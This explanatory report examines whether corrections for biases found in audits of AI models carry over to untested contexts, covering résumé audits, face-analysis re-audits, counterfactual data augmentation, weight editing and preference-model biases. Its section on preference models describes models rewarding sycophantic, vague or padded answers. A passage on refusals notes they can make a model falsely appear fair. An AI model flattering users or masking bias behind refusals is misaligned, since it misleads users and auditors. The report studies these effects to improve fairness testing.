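# Do corrections for biases found in audits of AI models carry over to untested contexts?

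## Bias audits, corrections and what transfer means

A bias audit is a test, often by outsiders, that compares a model's outputs on inputs differing only in a feature that should not matter, such as the name on a job application. Researchers run many such audits on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, because companies have begun to build them into recruitment software and lenders and hospitals may also use them to make decisions. When an audit finds a difference between groups, the developer can train the model to stop treating the groups differently and then repeat the audit. A better score is evidence that the correction works under the conditions tested. Employers, banks and hospitals will use the model with other instructions, in other languages and for other tasks, and the repeated audit provides no evidence about whether the correction works there.

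In this report, the audited context is the wording, answer format, language, persona and task in which the audit found the bias. A persona is an identity that the model adopts on instruction or attributes to the user. A held-out context is one that the developer reserved for testing the correction and did not use to build or tune it. Transfer means that a correction aimed at the audited context reduces the same bias in held-out contexts.

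### The paired audit

The basic design is older than language models. In a study of 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and White-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put language models in the employer's place. They took about 6,000 real postings for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and only their names differed. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to a single question: whether to advance this person to a phone screen. The measure is a subtraction:

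gap = share of White-named candidates who get a yes − share of Black-named candidates who get a yes

GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave both names the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs only the White-named candidate advanced, and in 443 only the Black-named one. The advancement rate for White-named candidates was therefore higher by (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.82 to 2.43.

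A counterfactual pair is two inputs that are identical except for the feature under test. Pairing makes even a small difference in the results interpretable. When only the name differs, a different answer must come from the name, which may suggest social class as well as race, or from randomness in the model.

The 2.12-point gap no longer appears in newer models. Every model in the panel from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap in favour of Black-named candidates. The largest such gap was 3.01 points, for Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no measurable gap.

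### A finding and its context

Each of those numbers comes from a narrow test. The prompt was in English and told the model to act as a human-resources manager, the profile was structured data, the answer was one word, and the openings were entry-level jobs in the United States. The results don't show how the same model would rank four candidates side by side or screen them in Spanish.

An audit's findings sometimes depend heavily on the set-up tested. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave résumés to three leading models of that year (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with an instruction not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, the racial gap was close to zero. When the prompt also described the company Meta and the models answered yes or no, all three favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The gap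 vanished again when the models had to reason before deciding. It returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, although this test used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.

Even equivalent wordings of a question can change a model's answers, though less than the raw counts suggest. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), 17.1 percent of model choices about a statement changed at least once across five phrasings of the same question. Some of that is noise, since repeating an identical prompt three times changed 6.3 percent of choices. Three different phrasings changed an average of 10.5 percent, so the wording itself accounts for roughly 4 points. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) reports a sharper effect for gender bias, where small edits to prompts from earlier studies frequently shifted the measured bias or reversed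 its direction.

Some evidence points the other way. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, followed up an earlier benchmark on charitable aid in which models favoured minority applicants when rating them singly but penalised some when ranking them side by side. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models in hiring, lending and medical triage and found no such reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and two paraphrases of the hiring instructions had no measurable effect. List order did affect the rankings. The first-listed candidate gained 0.11 positions, an effect comparable to or larger than that of any name. They still conclude that an audit is evidence only for the interface and wording it used.

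*Contextual StereoSet* (2026), which covers 13 models, makes the stronger claim that bias is a relation between model, context and standpoint rather than a fixed property of the model. The null results in hiring and lending suggest this is too strong as a general rule, since a result can be stable across contexts. But an auditor can only learn that a result is stable by testing it in other contexts. This also applies to results obtained after a correction.

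### Where a correction can act

A developer who wants to close a gap can change the prompt, the training data, the weights or the internal activations. The simplest option is to add a sentence to the prompt instructing the model to ignore race. In the training data, the developer can add counterfactual pairs so that the name stops predicting the answer, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. The weights are the numbers that training sets and that determine the model's behaviour. The developer can edit selected weights directly or change them by targeted fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small dataset aimed at one finding. The internal activations are the intermediate values that the model computes while it processes a particular input. To change these, the developer looks for a direction that separates, say, Black-named from White-named candidates,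 and resets every activation to the midpoint along it. Evidence about one of these four kinds of correction does not carry over to another. In hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, anti-bias prompts failed once company details were added, while an activation edit on open models, using directions taken from a separate synthetic dataset, kept the gap below 2.5 points in every set-up they tried.

### Four possible outcomes

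Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on résumé pairs until the racial gap in its yes-or-no screening decisions is almost gone. The correction has transferred if the gap also shrinks when a recruiter asks for a ranking or writes in Spanish, and it is local if the gap stays roughly the same in those cases. Spillover is a change, good or bad, in a bias that the correction did not target. For example, the fine-tuning on race might narrow the gap between men and women, or open a new one between younger and older applicants. Over-correction means that the model now favours the group it used to disadvantage, or that it suppresses relevant differences, for example by giving men and women identical advice on a medicine that is dangerous in pregnancy. One correction can have several of these effects in different contexts.

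The résumé audits contain patterns that resemble two of them. OpenAI's models went from +2.12 points in 2023 to −0.61 in 2024 (GPT-4o-mini) and then to about zero, which looks like over-correction followed by repair. Across the models tested, the race and gender gaps also moved together, and the only model that favoured White names was also the only one that favoured men. Gao and colleagues suggest a common cause in how developers train models after the initial training on text. That is plausible, but successive models differ in many ways, so comparing releases cannot isolate the effect of any single correction.

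### Measuring transfer

To compare a correction across contexts one needs a measure that does not depend on how large the gap was to begin with. The share of the gap closed is

c = (gap before − gap after) / gap before

A value of 1 means that the gap is gone, 0 that nothing changed, and a negative value that the gap grew. The same idea works for any test with a known ideal score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study of AI agents that devise training methods, divide the improvement over the untrained model by the distance from that model to a perfect score; with a gap of zero as the ideal, their formula reduces to the one above. Transfer can then be expressed as a ratio:

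transfer ratio = c in the held-out context / c in the audited context

In a hypothetical example, a developer corrects a model, and the gap in the audited context falls from 12 points to 2, so c = 10/12 = 0.83. In a held-out context, recruiters rank candidates, and the gap is the difference in how often each group makes the shortlist. That gap falls from 10 points to 9, so c = 1/10 = 0.10. The ratio is 0.10/0.83 = 0.12, which means about an eighth of the correction's effect carried over to the held-out context. Most people would call this a local correction.

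The ratio misleads when the starting gap is small. If a held-out gap falls from 1 point to 0.5, c is 0.50, but a small test can't distinguish that change from noise. With 24,024 pairs, the interval around the GPT-3.5-turbo result was about 0.3 points on either side. With 500 pairs and the same rate of disagreement, it would be around 2 points on either side, and c would be mostly noise. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues admit a test only if the untrained model scores between 0.05 and 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, and only if the test has at least 25 separately graded samples. The ratio also misleads when its denominator is small. If a correction closes 5 percent of the audited gap and, by chance, 10 percent of the held-out gap, the ratio is 2, and a correction that did very little appears to transfer very well.

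A reversed sign causes a different error. If the gap goes from +12 to −6, then c = 1.5, which is higher than the score for a complete correction. Using only the size of the gap gives 0.5, a fairer figure, but it hides the fact that a different group now loses out. If the held-out gap pointed the opposite way from the audited gap from the start, a correction that simply makes the model favour the group disadvantaged in the audit will shrink the audited gap and widen the held-out one. Names can also affect the answers when the gap is zero, because 500 pairs that favour one name cancel out 500 that favour the other. Counting the pairs with different answers reveals this effect. In the résumé audit, that count ranged from 547 to 3,643 among the models from 2024 onward.

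Refusals can make a bias look almost fully corrected when it isn't. For example, a model might say yes to 60 percent of White-named candidates and 48 percent of Black-named ones (again, invented figures). After training, it declines to judge nine applications in ten, regardless of name, and treats the rest as before. An auditor who counts a refusal as a no will now find rates of 6.0 and 4.8 percent, a gap of 1.2 points and c = 0.90, though the gap is still 12 points among the applications that get an answer. *Silenced Biases* (2025) is about biases that persist but are hidden by refusals, which make the model falsely appear fair. Audits that report a transfer ratio therefore also need to report the signed gaps before and after, their intervals, and the rates of refusal and acceptance.

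### What a fair held-out test needs

A held-out test can be too easy or irrelevant. A model can pass a test that reuses the audited prompts with new names by having learned what that kind of prompt looks like, while failure on a test of another problem shows little about the correction. Chen and colleagues address both problems by requiring the test to probe the same mechanism but draw on a different distribution, meaning another domain, another format or new scenarios. They give the example of deception. Lying under pressure and following an instruction to lie both produce false statements, but for different reasons, so a remedy for one may not help with the other. If a hiring audit found name bias in yes-or-no decisions on analysts, a fair held-out test of the correction might use rankings of nurses. Testing whether the model can write a flattering reference letter for a woman would probably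 measure something else, though where one mechanism ends and the next begins is often a judgement call.

The held-out context also cannot be used to choose the correction. A developer who tries ten corrections and keeps the one with the best held-out score has tuned on that context and needs another for the final test. The held-out gap has to exist before the correction, and the test has to be able to detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran checked what size of disparity they could detect by planting artificial ones of known size in their triage rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero.

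The researchers also found two ways such tests can go wrong unnoticed. When the applications in a ranking were identical except for race or a hobby, the models ranked them as tied every time, so the test could not detect any preference. And in one arm of the study, a change of wording seemed to shift the racial contrast by 0.32 points. The effect shrank to 0.01 once the researchers noticed that the groups had seen different applications and compared matching ones instead.

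### An early case: commercial face analysis

The first well-documented sequence of audit, correction and re-audit in AI comes from computer vision. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++) that classify a face as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist assigned the skin types. The error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8 percent for Microsoft, 34.5 percent for Face++ and 34.7 percent for IBM. For lighter-skinned men, it was at most 0.8 percent. The groups consisted of different people in different photographs, so this was not a paired audit. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on only the South African photographs, which were uniform in quality, and found the same pattern.

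All three companies released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs. Error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst subgroups fell from 20.8 points to 1.52 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.71 at IBM, so c, the share of the gap that was closed, is about 0.93, 0.89 and 0.51. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had much higher error rates on darker-skinned women, at 31.37 and 22.50 percent. Nobody had measured those two in 2017, so it is unknown whether they had improved since then.

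These figures are impressive, but they all come from the audited context, with the same photographs and the same task. They also depend on the scoring rule. In its own replication, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 percent on darker-skinned women, compared with 16.97 percent in the re-audit, because IBM counted only classifications its system made with more than 99 percent confidence.

In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested tasks outside the first audit. Their paper, *Saving Face* (2020), used pictures of 80 celebrities, 20 for each combination of gender and lighter or darker skin, to test services from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on five tasks. Microsoft and Amazon had already been through a public audit of gender classification and released updates, but Clarifai had not. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best- and worst-served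 subgroups.

| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The two audited companies had almost no gap left on the audited task, but they had gaps of about 29 points on age with the same faces. Raji and colleagues cautiously suggest that public audits may only move companies to fix the tasks on which they were audited. A local correction would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that the correction was local, because no one had measured the age gaps before the updates and c for that task cannot be computed. Age is also the harder task, with an overall accuracy of 74 percent for Microsoft and 58 percent for Amazon, so there was more room for a gap. Difficulty alone is a poor explanation,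 however, because Clarifai was the least accurate of the three on age and had the smallest gap.

Face services may well use a separate classifier for each task, in which case new training data for gender could not have affected age estimates. A language model, by contrast, uses one set of weights for everything it does, so a correction to those weights and its side effects can both reach contexts that nobody tested.

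## How a correction is built from an audit finding

An audit produces a measurement, such as a 12-point gap between two groups of applicants, and a developer can't train a model on a measurement alone. Training needs examples and a loss function, which scores the model's errors so that training can reduce them. How the developer turns the finding into examples limits which cases the correction can affect. For instance, a rule that swaps "he" and "she" doesn't change a text that reveals gender only through a first name.

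Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) is a widely used way to make the examples. The developer chooses the feature that should not matter, writes a rule that changes it, applies the rule to produce counterfactual pairs, discards the bad pairs and trains the model on the rest.

### Origins of the swap rule

An early use of CDA was in coreference resolution, the task of working out who a pronoun refers to. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, wrote 3,160 test sentences about people in 40 occupations. A neural system of the time scored 74.9 out of 100 when the correct answer matched a stereotype (a nurse who is "she") and 47.7 when it did not.

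To correct the system, they asked crowd workers to rewrite phrases from a general text corpus for the opposite gender. They extracted swap rules from these edits and applied them to the whole training corpus. They then trained the system on both the original and the swapped text, with names replaced by placeholders, and gave it debiased word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. The accuracy gap between the stereotyped sentences and the others fell from 27.2 points to 2.1. Average accuracy stayed at 61.3, because the system lost about 12.5 points on the stereotyped sentences and gained about as much on the others.

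None of the swapped text came from the test sentences, so this is modest early evidence of transfer. But the swapped text was only one of three changes that reduced the gap. On a separate set of development sentences, placeholders alone cut the gap from 26.6 to 21.3, the swapped text cut it to 5.9, and the new embeddings cut it to 1.1.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, gave the method its name and a general definition. Let D be a training set of inputs x with correct outputs y, and let c be a rule that rewrites an input so that only the chosen feature changes. The enlarged training set is

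D′ = D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}

The copy keeps the original output y, so each output occurs equally often with either value of the feature, and the feature no longer helps the model predict the output. Keeping the same output is only right where the feature should not affect the answer, which excludes cases such as medicines that are dangerous in pregnancy.

Lu and colleagues used this method to cut occupational gender bias in one coreference system by 66 percent on their own measure, with almost no change in accuracy (67.2 before, 67.4 after). They also found that bias grew as they kept training on the uncorrected data. A model that associates "he" with doctors predicts such data better, so ordinary training reinforces the association.

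### Where swapping breaks

Suppose an audit finds that a model associates engineers with men, and the training data contain the sentence "The engineer said that her manager had promoted her." The developer wants to add its counterpart, "The engineer said that his manager had promoted him."

The simplest rule is a dictionary that swaps each gendered word for its counterpart, but it fails on this sentence. "Her" corresponds to "his" before a noun and to "him" as an object, so a one-to-one dictionary produces either "him manager" or "had promoted his". Both 2018 papers solved this with part-of-speech tags, which label each word's grammatical role.

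A dictionary of word swaps can also change words it should leave alone. The list in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) pairs "father" with "mother" and "manager" with "manageress". In a sentence about an engineer and their manager, that list would change the manager's gender too, so the original and swapped sentences would no longer differ only in the engineer's gender. The list also treats "manager", the ordinary word for the job, as male.

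Names make swapping harder still. If the sentence begins with "Maria" instead of "The engineer", swapping the pronouns gives "Maria said that his manager had promoted him." Lu and colleagues avoided such sentences by leaving gendered words unchanged when they refer to a named person, so that Queen Elizabeth does not become King Elizabeth. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *It's All in the Name* that this exception can backfire. If a text calls Tom a powerful executive and then refers to him as "he", the rule leaves the pronoun unchanged, but CDA still adds the copy to the original, so the training data contain the male executive twice. Replacing names with placeholders makes the swap possible, but *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) objects that real texts contain real names, so the associations with gender persist when the model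 is used.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues also swapped names. They took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender from United States Social Security records and paired them by frequency and by how strongly each name belongs to one gender. Both criteria are necessary. Pairing by frequency alone could match "Taylor", which men and women share, with "John", so a sentence about a male Taylor would still be about a man after the swap. Pairing by gender alone could match "James" with the rare "Sybil", which would then occur mostly in sentences written about men and become a new marker for them.

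Their results for word embeddings are dated, but they show how much the swap rule matters. In embeddings trained on a news corpus, plain CDA roughly halved the association of men with maths and women with art, from an effect size of 1.32 to 0.67. It did not reduce the effect size on a test of careers and family, which marks gender by first names and went from 1.74 to 1.79. Combining name pairs with random substitution (described below) brought the effect sizes to −0.19 for maths and art and 1.45 for careers and family. On Wikipedia text, plain CDA with the same word list barely changed even the maths and art result, from 1.64 to 1.58.

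In languages with grammatical gender, swapping one word requires changing others. A Spanish version of the example is "La ingeniera dijo que su jefe la había ascendido", which becomes "El ingeniero dijo que su jefe lo había ascendido". The noun changes, and "la" becomes "el" where it is an article but "lo" where it is a pronoun. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that analyses the grammar of a sentence, changes the gender of one noun, infers which other words have to agree with it, and rewrites those words in their new forms.

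The gender-conversion method got 90 percent of word forms right in Spanish and 87 percent in Hebrew, where verbs carry gender too. Most errors were missed changes. In Spanish, about 93 percent of the gender changes it made were correct, but it made only about 74 percent of the changes needed. In a phrase such as "un ingeniero y escritor" (an engineer and writer), it may change "ingeniero" but leave "escritor" masculine, because it doesn't detect that both nouns refer to one person. Training on the converted sentences still reduced gender stereotyping in small language models by a factor of 2.5 on average across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian.

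### Generating and filtering the pairs

Adding a swapped copy of every document gives the corpus unnatural statistics, such as nearly every word occurring an even number of times. Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore proposed counterfactual data substitution, which swaps each whole document with a probability of one half and replaces the original instead of adding a copy.

Swapped sentences can also be unlike anything in the model's original training data, and fine-tuning on them can make the model less fluent. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) introduces Context-CDA, a method meant to prevent this. It flips the gendered words as usual and then has a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rephrase the result with more context.

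A filter follows, because a small model may learn badly from a larger model's prose. For each rewritten sentence x, the method samples several rephrasings, groups those with the same meaning into clusters C₁, C₂ and so on, and computes the semantic entropy

SE(x) ≈ −(1/|C|) Σⱼ log p(Cⱼ | x)

A high value means the sentence is ambiguous or unpredictable to the small model. The method discards the 30 percent of sentences with the highest values.

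Parihar and colleagues trained models on news commentary and tested them on StereoSet, a benchmark with stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and meaningless versions of each sentence. Its stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model gives the stereotyped version a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one, so 50 is ideal. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the score fell from 63.17 to 57.34 with plain CDA and to 56.13 with Context-CDA. The two methods differed more in fluency, measured as the percentage of cases in which the model gives a meaningful version a higher probability than a meaningless one. Fluency fell from 77.46 to 69.61 with plain CDA, but only to 75.25 with Context-CDA.

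BERT, another older model, showed the same pattern, improving slightly on bias and regaining most of the lost fluency. All five models in the study were small, and the method covered only men and women. Rewriting also weakens the logic of CDA, because once a larger model adds context to one member of a pair, the two differ in more than gender. The added context could also bring in stereotypes of its own.

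A rewriter can also cover too few of the possible counterparts. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, start from the property that CDA is supposed to produce, counterfactual invariance. A model's internal representation Γ has this property if

Γ(x) = Γ(x′)

for every text x′ that x could have been if the feature had been different. They prove that pairs built only from the likeliest reading of each text do not guarantee it.

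Their example is a model that judges whether product reviews are helpful, which should not depend on whether the reviewer liked the product. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward and the rest are sarcastic. A rewriter who sees a warm review assumes the customer was satisfied and writes the cold review that customer would have written about a product they disliked. But the warm review may have come from a sarcastic reviewer who disliked the product and would have written a neutral review if they had liked it. That neutral version never enters the training data, so the model can still treat neutral reviews differently.

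Something similar could happen with résumés if a developer turns men into women by changing only the first name. The new pairs would omit résumés that indicate gender in other ways, such as by listing membership of a women's football team. Mouli and colleagues recommend generating counterparts for all likely readings. Their theorem shows that a guarantee is missing but gives no estimate of how often real corrections fail for this reason. Low variety in the pairs is, however, one suspected cause of CDA's often poor generalisation.

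### Training objectives

Once the pairs exist, the developer needs a loss function. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(y | x), summed over all (x, y) in D′

where θ stands for the model's weights and p_θ(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to the correct output. When the model is simply learning to predict text, the text itself takes the place of y.

In a hypothetical corpus, 80 of 100 sentences about engineers use "he" and 20 use "she". Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped, which makes 100 of each. Parihar and colleagues also mention a one-sided variant that trains only on the swapped sentences. In this example, 80 of those use "she" and 20 use "he", and the developer relies on that imbalance to offset the bias the model learned earlier. Too little of this training leaves some of the old bias, and too much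 could reverse it.

A preference model, which scores or ranks answers and which developers use to train or evaluate other models, learns from comparisons. For a question Q, let r(Q, R) be its score for answer R. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that it prefers R₁ to R₂ with probability

P(R₁ ≻ R₂ | Q) = σ(r(Q, R₁) − r(Q, R₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training then minimises

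L = − log σ(r(Q, R_chosen) − r(Q, R_rejected))

To correct a bias, the developer supplies pairs of answers in which the rejected answer has the unwanted feature. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the predicted probability that it is preferred is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 1 point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training to reduce the loss therefore raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

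A developer can also penalise any difference between a model's outputs for the two members of a pair:

L = L_task + λ · [KL(P‖P′) + KL(P′‖P)]

P is the model's probability distribution over answers to x, and P′ is its distribution over answers to the counterpart c(x). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(a) log(P(a)/P′(a)) over all answers a, which is zero when the distributions are identical. λ sets how much equal treatment counts relative to L_task, the loss on the original task. Consistency training, which teaches a model to answer variants of a prompt the same way, uses the same idea.

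The penalty can be computed without a correct answer, which helps when nobody knows whether a particular applicant deserves an interview. If a model says yes with a probability of 0.60 to one name and 0.48 to the other, the bracket is about 0.058. At 0.55 and 0.53 it is about 0.0016. Shrinking the gap to one sixth makes the bracket about 36 times smaller, so the pressure on the model weakens as the gap closes. The bracket is also zero if the model always rejects both applicants, so L_task has to keep the model useful.

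### Editing weights: the two losses of BiasEdit

Fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model. BiasEdit, a method by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, changes only a few layers and trains small auxiliary networks to work out the changes. For each sentence, StereoSet supplies three versions, and in the paper's example "Girls tend to be more … than boys" takes the words "soft", "determined" and "fish". The debiasing loss applies the symmetric penalty to the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions:

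L_d = KL(P_new(stereotyped) ‖ P_new(anti-stereotyped)) + KL(P_new(anti-stereotyped) ‖ P_new(stereotyped))

P_new refers to the model after the edit. Minimising this loss makes "soft" and "determined" equally likely. Minimised alone, it can also wreck the model's command of language, so a retention loss keeps the probability of the meaningless version where it was:

L_r = KL(P_old(meaningless) ‖ P_new(meaningless))

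The total loss is L_d + λL_r. An editor network receives the gradient of L_d, which measures how L_d changes with each selected weight, and outputs the amount to add to each one. In Llama-3-8B, these weights are in the last two blocks of layers. The retention loss, L_r, reduced the damage to GPT-2-medium's fluency but did not eliminate it. In the gender tests, the model's fluency score fell by 52 points without L_r and by about 9 with it.

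BiasEdit moved the stereotype scores much closer to 50 than the older methods in the comparison did. For Llama-3-8B, it changed the gender score from 72.25 to 49.18, race from 65.01 to 53.51 and religion from 60.87 to 51.13. Xu and colleagues ran CDA only on GPT-2-medium, where CDA reduced the gender score from 65.58 to 63.29 and BiasEdit reduced it to 49.42.

These figures are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. The words that fill the blank in the test sentences did not occur in the editors' training data, but the format was the same, and the editors computed their edits from batches of test sentences at test time. The scores therefore show how well BiasEdit equalises the probabilities of sentences that the developer already has. The debiasing tests also measured only the probabilities of given sentences, not answers to questions or free text. Equal probability is a narrow goal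 too, since a model may assign the same probability to two sweeping claims about girls when that probability is fairly high.

### Five biases of preference models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) carried out both the audit and the correction in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. The biases they studied concern kinds of answers rather than groups of people. Preference models may reward an answer for its length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) or vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). A chatbot trained with such a model can learn to produce these features instead of better answers.

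The audit used 100 English questions per bias. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The sycophancy questions were synthetic and expressed an opinion, and the vagueness questions were about language processing research. GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote its answer to strengthen one feature. In the jargon example, it changed a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

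Rewriting can change more than the intended feature, for instance by making the prose smoother. GPT-4o therefore rewrote the new version again to remove the feature, and the audit compared the two rewritten answers. Because both had been rewritten, the side effects of rewriting should largely cancel out. However, the paper's appendix gives the prompt for removing flattery in place of the one for removing lists. This may be a copying error, but if the researchers used that prompt, the pairs meant to test structure did not isolate it.

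Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness the judges were the researchers themselves. With R for the plain answer, R′ for the one with the feature and N for the number of pairs, the two measures are

skew = (number of pairs in which the model prefers R′) / N

miscalibration = (number of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree) / N

Ideally, a model's skew matches the human one, because people sometimes prefer a list or a longer answer. Matching the skew is easier than agreeing with people on each pair. If people and a model both prefer the longer answer in 34 of 100 pairs, their skews are identical, but they would disagree on 68 pairs if the two sets of 34 don't overlap.

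The researchers tested four open preference models, which they call reward models, and three commercial language models acting as judges. The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1 percent of pairs, compared with 33.7 percent for people. The reward models chose the structured answer in 89.5 percent of pairs, about as often as people did. They chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people, but the commercial judges chose it in about 75 to 85 percent of pairs, compared with about 50 percent for people. Overall, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases.

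The reward models seem to have amplified weak patterns in their training data, which partly explains their biases. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, human annotators chose the structured answer 65.5 percent of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time. In the audit pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

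### Correcting the five biases

To correct the reward models' bias toward a feature such as jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues selected comparisons from the training data in which neither answer had that feature. They then used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the chosen answer as the preferred one. They made between 500 and 1,000 such examples per bias. For the structure and jargon biases, they also mixed in some ordinary comparisons. They then fine-tuned the four reward models on this data.

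This correction differs from counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) as Lu and colleagues defined it. With their swapped copies, the feature no longer helps predict the label. Here, the new examples contain the feature only in the losing answer, so the model learns to score answers lower when they have it. That can cancel an existing preference for the feature, but in contexts where the model has no excess preference, it will over-correct.

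Averaged over the five biases, miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and the absolute difference between the models' skew and the human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. These drops closed about 0.18 and 0.51 of the gaps, respectively. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of preference models, stayed about the same. The table gives the changes for each bias in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

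| Bias | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Vagueness and jargon account for nearly all of the average improvement in miscalibration, and they are the only features whose confidence intervals exclude zero. The intervals are probably somewhat too wide, because the formula treats the results before and after training as independent even though the models judged the same pairs. Agreement with people seems to have become slightly worse for structure and sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to over-correction, because the reward models did not favour these features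 more than people did. Only the commercial judges clearly favoured sycophancy more than people did, and the researchers did not fine-tune them.

They also trained reward models to correct for length, jargon and vagueness together, using 500 examples of each. Skew fell from 60.1 to 45.2 percent on length, from 47.5 to about 23 percent on jargon (compared with 20.9 percent for people), and from about 61 to 38.5 percent on vagueness. Miscalibration fell about as much as it did with separate training, though less for vagueness, and RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9 percent. A single model can therefore be trained to reduce all three biases at once.

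The counterfactual examples and the test questions came from different collections, which suggests that the correction transfers to new questions. The evidence is weaker for structure and jargon, because their test questions came from Chatbot Arena, as did the ordinary comparisons mixed into their training data. GPT-4o also wrote the biased answers for both training and testing, using the same rewriting prompts. A reward model could have learned to recognise the kind of jargon GPT-4o writes, and the study doesn't show whether it would also mark down jargon from a human expert or another chatbot. All tests used single questions in English. Single questions are a particularly weak test of sycophancy, because a model may give in only after a user has objected several times. The researchers also didn't train a chatbot with the corrected reward models, so it is unknown whether its answers would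 have become less vague.

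## New wordings, tests and task formats

The examples a developer trains on contain only some of the forms a bias can take. Whether a correction works on the rest depends partly on coverage, meaning which features the training examples vary. The clearest experiments on coverage involve ordinary language tasks rather than social bias. Between 2020 and 2023, several research groups trained models on edited sentences and tested them on other kinds of edit. They used BERT and its successor RoBERTa, which are small and old, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to a current chatbot, but the reason narrow training failed is more general.

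### What a model learns from one kind of edit

Joshi and He (2021) begin *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* with an example from natural language inference, where a model classifies whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence describes a woman next to her two children, who are eating pizza. The second states that the two children are eating something, which follows from the first. An annotator then changes "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence, and the correct answer becomes "contradiction". A model that trains on both versions learns to rely on the verb, because nothing else differs between them. Changing "two" to "three" would also have produced a contradiction, but a model that relies only on verbs will miss it.

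Unlike the swaps in counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) for bias, this edit changes a feature that matters, so the correct answer changes too. The result is still relevant to bias corrections because in both cases the model learns from the contrast between the original and edited examples.

Joshi and He formalise the problem with a linear model. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has genuine features x_r, which predict the label everywhere, and spurious features x_s, which predict it in the training data but perhaps not elsewhere:

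x_r | y ~ N(yμ_r, σ_r²I)

x_s | y ~ N(yμ_s, σ_s²I)

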